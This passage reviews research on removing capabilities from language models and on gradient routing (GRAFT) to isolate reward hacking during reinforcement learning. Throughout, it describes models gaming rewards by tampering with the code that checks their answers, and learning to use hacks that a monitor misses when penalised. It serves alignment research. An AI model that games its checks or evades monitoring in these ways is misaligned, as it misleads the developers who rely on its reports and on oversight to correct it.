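Roland and colleagues reply that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks, though they accept that it may not give the whole picture. Rathi and Radford's results give some direct support, since their filtered models had higher loss on medical text and scored at chance on medical exams. Such tests are difficult with small models. Shilov and colleagues considered theirs too small for meaningful results on WMDP, since a low score isn't evidence of removal if the model would have failed the questions anyway. Measuring the loss on the correct answers,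 as Glarou and Jaggi did, is a useful intermediate step because that loss can change while accuracy stays near chance. An evaluation of a larger model should include real tasks, after first confirming that the full model can do them.

The larger models that Roland and colleagues tested were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Suppose that a small, unrestricted model has a loss of 3.0 on virology and a large one has a loss of 2.3. If deleting a module raises the large model's loss to 2.6, it still predicts virology better than the small model does. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model therefore needs a fixed standard for what the model must be unable to do, as well as a measure of how much its loss rose.

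### Entangled subjects

Some loss of useful knowledge may be unavoidable when capabilities are entangled, meaning that they depend on the same knowledge or skills. In the medical experiment, every method, including plain document filtering, made the model worse at biology.

Cloud and colleagues do not claim that gradient routing avoids this problem, but they expect it to preserve more of the useful knowledge for the same amount of dangerous knowledge removed. The medical experiment suggests that methods do differ in this way. DETER raised the loss on medical answers about seven times as much as the loss on biology answers, while the ratio was about three for document filtering and token filtering. Roland and colleagues think that no method may be able to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap enough.

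An evaluator should report results for neighbouring subjects separately, because if biology is 4% of the retain data, even severe damage to it will barely change the average. The best reference is a model trained on filtered data, which shows how much of the damage comes from the missing text and how much the removal method has added.

### Knowledge the model can read or work out

Even complete removal only takes knowledge out of the weights. A user can paste virology papers into the prompt, and a capable model might use them to answer questions it otherwise could not. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with filtering, and regard removal as one layer of defence among several. A sufficiently capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from the general biology and chemistry it still knows. The experiments with SGTM and GRAM tested neither possibility.

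On the forum LessWrong, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue that removal remains useful in these cases. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor users' prompts and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The attacker also has to find the material and pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens of it, whereas they could simply question a model that already had the virology knowledge.

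The argument about monitoring does not apply to models with public weights, because users can run them privately. The argument about cost still applies, but it is weaker if a short document can supply the missing knowledge. An evaluator can test this by giving the ablated model increasing amounts of virology text in its prompt and recording how much it needs to complete a task that the full model can do without help.

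## Routing unwanted behaviour during post-training

A developer can label virology papers before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the labels have to come from a monitor, which can be a program or another language model. In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* introduced GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which uses a monitor's flags to route reward hacking to a removable adapter.

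### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward function measures, which is rarely exactly what the developer wants. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training task in which researchers can measure the difference between the two exactly. The model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers, using each once. It can also read and edit the code that checks its answer.

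The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct under the original rules. Training uses only the proxy, and a response counts as reward hacking if

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

A model can hack by weakening the check or by swapping the problem for an easier one.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before running reinforcement learning again. Only 1.2% of those solutions were hacks, but two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went on to hack in more than 80% of their responses.

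### How a penalty can teach the hacks a monitor misses

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags a response. Suppose that honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and that two kinds of hack always succeed. The monitor catches one kind and misses the other. The average rewards are then:

| Strategy | No monitor | Penalty of 1 when flagged | Gradient routing |
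|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hack that the monitor catches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hack that the monitor misses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If training penalises the hack that a monitor flags, the model's best strategy is the hack that the monitor misses. Gradient routing uses the flag only to choose which parameters to update. It does not change the reward, so the model gains nothing by switching from the flagged hack to the missed one.

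The pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made random mistakes. The simulated monitors reduced hacking at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the risk that the model would learn to evade the monitor.

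A penalty can work well when the monitor catches all of the unwanted behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues penalized every hack in their task, which reduced hacking to below 20% while the true reward kept rising. They note that every hack in this task involves tampering with a file, so a simple file comparison can catch them all. The case for routing therefore depends on the monitor missing some of the unwanted behaviour.

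### The gridworld experiment

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues trained a grid-walking agent with the same reward for reaching a diamond or a ghost, and used labels showing which it had reached to choose which expert to update. When used by itself, the diamond expert beat their baselines even when only 1% of squares were observed.

Other researchers later reproduced the experiment and found that early stopping, a simple baseline, did about as well as gradient routing. With ordinary training, the agent's true performance rose, then fell as the agent learned to exploit the missing labels. The researchers set aside some of the labelled episodes for testing and kept the version of the agent that scored best on them. At 1% observation, this agent did only slightly worse than the one trained with gradient routing.

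Much of routing's original advantage therefore came from comparing it with a baseline that had trained for too long. But early stopping needs correct and representative held-out labels. If a monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, it will also miss it in the held-out responses, and the developer won't see when to stop. GRAFT's experiments test monitors with this flaw.

### How GRAFT works

GRAFT freezes the existing model and adds two small adapters to the MLP layer in every block:

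$$\mathrm{output}(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) + E_R(x) + E_F(x)$$

The retain adapter, E_R, is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter, E_F, to learn the unwanted behaviour. Each is a narrow MLP whose last matrix starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect at first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each had 64 hidden units per layer, and the two together added about 0.7% to the model's size.

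LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than small MLPs, although Roland and colleagues had found the two about equally good in pretraining. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W produce W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any values, they would receive the same gradient, so each unflagged response would change both in the same way. The researchers expect a weaker version of this problem at low rank. Separate MLPs avoid it because each has its own hidden units.

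In each training step, the model writes responses in two environments. The target environment teaches the task but allows hacks. The anchor environment is a similar one without hacks, and the model uses only the retain adapter there.

| Response | Active adapters | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Target, flagged | Both | None | Doubled |
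| Anchor | Retain only | Normal | None |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the model without it. The anchor environment trains the model in this form, but the target environment never does.

#### What the label covers

For a response o of T tokens to a prompt q, the loss is essentially

$$\ell = -\frac{\hat{a}}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

leaving out a limit on how far one step can change the probabilities. The advantage â is a single number that measures how much better or worse the response did than others to the same prompt. The sum covers only the response, as in response-only loss.

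The monitor also classifies each response as a whole, based on its content. If one line of a 500-token response tampers with the check, all 500 tokens, including any correct arithmetic, update only the forget adapter. Reward targeting, by contrast, treats tokens differently depending on whether they are in the reasoning or the final answer.

With U, F and A for the unflagged, flagged and anchor responses, and N for their total number, the gradients for the two adapters are

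$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\Big[\sum_{U}\ell + \sum_{A}\ell\Big], \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\Big[\sum_{U}\ell + 2\sum_{F}\ell\Big]$$

#### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

The factor of 2 compensates for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without this factor, a flagged response would change the model about half as much as an unflagged one, so training would reinforce flagged hacks more weakly than missed ones, much as a penalty does.

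GRAFT also calculates the advantage differently. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used here, generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. GRAFT takes the average over unflagged responses only. Suppose a group has two flagged responses with rewards of 1 and 1, and two unflagged ones with rewards of 1 and 0. The ordinary average is 0.75, so before the division the unflagged responses have advantages of +0.25 and −0.75. The retain adapter would then learn mostly from negative advantages, which the researchers found made the deployed model less stable. GRAFT's average is 0.5, which gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If the monitor flags the whole group, GRAFT uses the ordinary average.

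The optimizer needs a correction too, because Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Suppose that half the responses are flagged, that each would contribute a gradient of 1 to each adapter, and that there are no anchor responses. Routing makes the average gradient 0.5 for the retain adapter and 1.5 for the forget adapter. Adam would divide 0.5 by 0.5 and 1.5 by 1.5, and both adapters would move equally far. GRAFT instead estimates the size from the gradient ḡ that each adapter would have without routing:

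$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar{g}^2$$

Adam's step is proportional to m/√v, where m and v are running averages and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly they change. Here ḡ is 1 for both adapters, so the steps keep their intended sizes of 0.5 and 1.5. They add up to 2, the same total as for two adapters trained without routing.

### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

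The researchers tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on the solutions that Khalifa and colleagues used, and it then hacked in 4.7% of its responses. Their monitor caught every hack of the most blatant kind and missed all others. They ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and every other method with three.

With no intervention, the model hacked in most responses, and two of the three runs collapsed. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using the hack the monitor could catch but used another kind in about 26% of responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

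With GRAFT, the model used the flagged hack in up to 38% of responses before the researchers deleted the forget adapter and in 1.6% afterwards. When they trained two adapters without routing and deleted one, the rate was still about 22%, so deletion alone doesn't explain GRAFT's result.

GRAFT's model also learned the task. On a version of the puzzles that could not be hacked, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, although the scores in one of the paper's tables, 60.2% and 79.2%, imply a gain of 19 points. Training only in the anchor environment, which consisted of programming problems, improved this score slightly. GRAFT did about as well without the anchor environment, scoring 77.8% with a hack rate of 0.4% over three seeds.

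A developer who relied on the monitor might well choose the wrong model. The researchers ranked the models trained by the other methods by proxy reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks, a measure that uses only information available to a developer. The top-ranked model was trained with the reward penalty and hacked in 28% of its responses.

The forget adapter learned more than the particular hack that the monitor flagged. On LeetCode programming problems, the model hacked in about 40% of responses with both adapters on, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly used a kind of hack that wasn't possible in Countdown-Code. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. But this transfer was fragile. In four of five other prompt versions, which resembled the training format less, the forget adapter hardly increased hacking, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3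 to 7 points.

### Six small environments

The researchers chose simpler tasks for a 135-million-parameter model, SmolLM2, so that they could vary the reward and the monitor. In one task, the model answered questions about everyday objects and received extra reward for adding any of four filler words when the question was about colour. The monitor detected only three of the words, and under a reward penalty the model learned to use the fourth.

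In all six environments, the reward penalty and discarding flagged responses both left high rates of the hacks that the monitor missed. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates after deletion and still improved on the starting model at the intended tasks. Before deletion, its models hacked but didn't favour the forms that the monitor missed, as expected if the flags don't affect the reward.

GRAFT did use some penalties here, because the researchers couldn't find suitable anchor environments for such a small model. They instead trained the retain adapter in the target environment with a penalty on flagged responses. They used one of these anchor responses for every four ordinary ones, so the deployed model had some training against the monitor, though much less than the penalty baseline. Anchor training also mattered more than in Countdown-Code. Without it, task performance fell almost to zero in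 two environments and below the starting model's in a third.

In a further test, the monitor randomly missed some hacks of the kinds it could detect. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every detection rate tested, even when the monitor flagged only 10% of detectable hacks, but it often did worse on the task itself.

### Fine-tuning on recorded transcripts

For GRAFT's supervised version, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of multi-step programming tasks, half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled a random fifth of the hacking records and left all other records unlabelled, so about 44% of the unlabelled records contained hacking. They used a random 1% of the unlabelled records as anchor data.

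The test used 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told the model to look for shortcuts. With that prompt, GRAFT's model hacked on none of the tasks. The untrained model and a model trained only on the honest records each hacked on about 30%, and the two-adapter model without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT's model solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on honest records.

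GRAFT had less of an advantage without the prompt. Most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the two adapters without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Removing only the labelled hacks from the dataset did worse than most methods, so the same labels were more useful for routing than for filtering.

The experiment used one training run per method. Even a result of zero in 99 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The researchers also note that developers may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction to look for shortcuts.

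Deleting the forget adapter can't fully explain the zero hacking rate, because the original weights were frozen, and with those weights alone the model hacked on about 30% of tasks when prompted. The retain adapter must therefore have learned to counteract hacking. It may have been offsetting a forget adapter that encouraged hacking, much as Cloud and colleagues suspected that their original neurons made some words less likely to offset added neurons that made them more likely. If so, some of the hacking ability is suppressed rather than removed, and a relearning test would be needed to find out how easily it returns.

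### Inoculation prompting and preventative steering

Two other methods encourage a behaviour during training to keep the final model from adopting it. One, inoculation prompting, trains the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the behaviour, then omits the instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model entirely on solutions that hacked programming tests. With two of their four instructions, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

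The size of the gradient offers one explanation for why this can work. When a model assigns probability p to a choice, the gradient that raises that choice's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the model hacks with probability 0.1, the factor is 0.9, but if an instruction raises that probability to 0.8, the factor falls to 0.2, so a hacked example changes the weights much less. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly produced a behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing it afterwards. But the effect of wording could be unpredictable. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

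Preventative steering changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. The developer finds a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the behaviour, adds it during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already produces the behaviour, training pushes the weights less towards producing it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on flattery and made-up facts in three models. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the measured level of these traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, the level was between 28% and 95%, but the steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests.

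For Countdown-Code, the GRAFT researchers calculated the steering direction from the difference between activations on hacked and honest responses. They tried several inoculation instructions and reported the best. Steering and inoculation both reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and both scored lower than GRAFT on the task. The table shows how the models trained on Countdown-Code behaved on the LeetCode problems, with the different kinds of hack added together.

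| Method | Responses that hack | Average share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 29% |
| No intervention | 63% | 20% |
| Preventative steering | 43% | 19% |
| Reward penalty | 39% | 26% |
| Inoculation prompting | 25% | 26% |
| Two adapters, no routing | 25% | 29% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 10% | 31% |

GRAFT had an advantage in this comparison because its anchor environment also consisted of LeetCode problems, though in a form that didn't allow hacking. The results for inoculation prompting are uncertain because they varied widely between the three seeds and because the researchers didn't tune its learning rate separately, although they did for GRAFT, the reward penalty and steering.

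Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT when only half the Countdown-Code prompts allowed hacks. The model could then keep learning the task from the other half, and every method reached about the same task performance. Since inoculation prompting needs no adapters and no monitor during training, it is probably the first thing to try in such cases. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained with inoculation prompting still misbehaved under certain system prompts, including a harmless one.

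An inoculation adapter is closer to GRAFT. The developer first trains an adapter on the unwanted behaviour, then freezes it and leaves it on while the rest of the model learns. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared such adapters with two others. A random adapter did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, but one trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat in several cases, so what the adapter has learned matters. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. GRAFT's forget adapter keeps learning throughout training, so it can follow changes in the model's behaviour.

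### How GRAFT can fail

GRAFT's deployed model still learns from every hack that the monitor misses, because unflagged responses update both adapters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* suggests three reasons why the model learns so little from them. First, a model that already earns full reward from flagged hacks may explore other hacks less, which fits the Countdown-Code runs, where no new kinds of hack emerged. Second, the forget adapter may already make missed hacks likely, so they produce smaller updates, as in inoculation prompting. Third, the forget adapter may take up most of each update by absorption.

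The evidence for absorption is weak. In exploratory tests with small models, gradient sizes differed less clearly between the two adapters than between the regions in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model.

Removal fails if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. In a small environment based on addition, the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could catch and which it missed. GRAFT's deployed model then hacked about 60% of the time. A developer can't easily predict such a failure, because it depends on how undetected hacks relate to detected ones.

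The model can also lose useful skill when the forget adapter is removed. Honest responses update both adapters, so the forget adapter may hold part of what the model learns about the task. In several of the small environments, a reward penalty produced better task performance than GRAFT.

GRAFT does worst when hacking completely replaces honest attempts. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every prompt, so it never produced a correct solution for the retain adapter to learn from. GRAFT can't fix this because it doesn't change the reward. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile in more cases.

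The researchers also chose tasks and monitors where they knew penalties would fail, and didn't measure how often this happens in practice. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, whereas a developer would probably use a language model, whose mistakes may be less regular. All the reinforcement learning tasks ended after a single response.

A developer with several monitors can use some to set penalties and others to route updates. Penalties would make sense for the monitors that are hardest to evade, such as a file comparison that catches all tampering, and routing would make sense for monitors that are likely to miss some unwanted behaviour.
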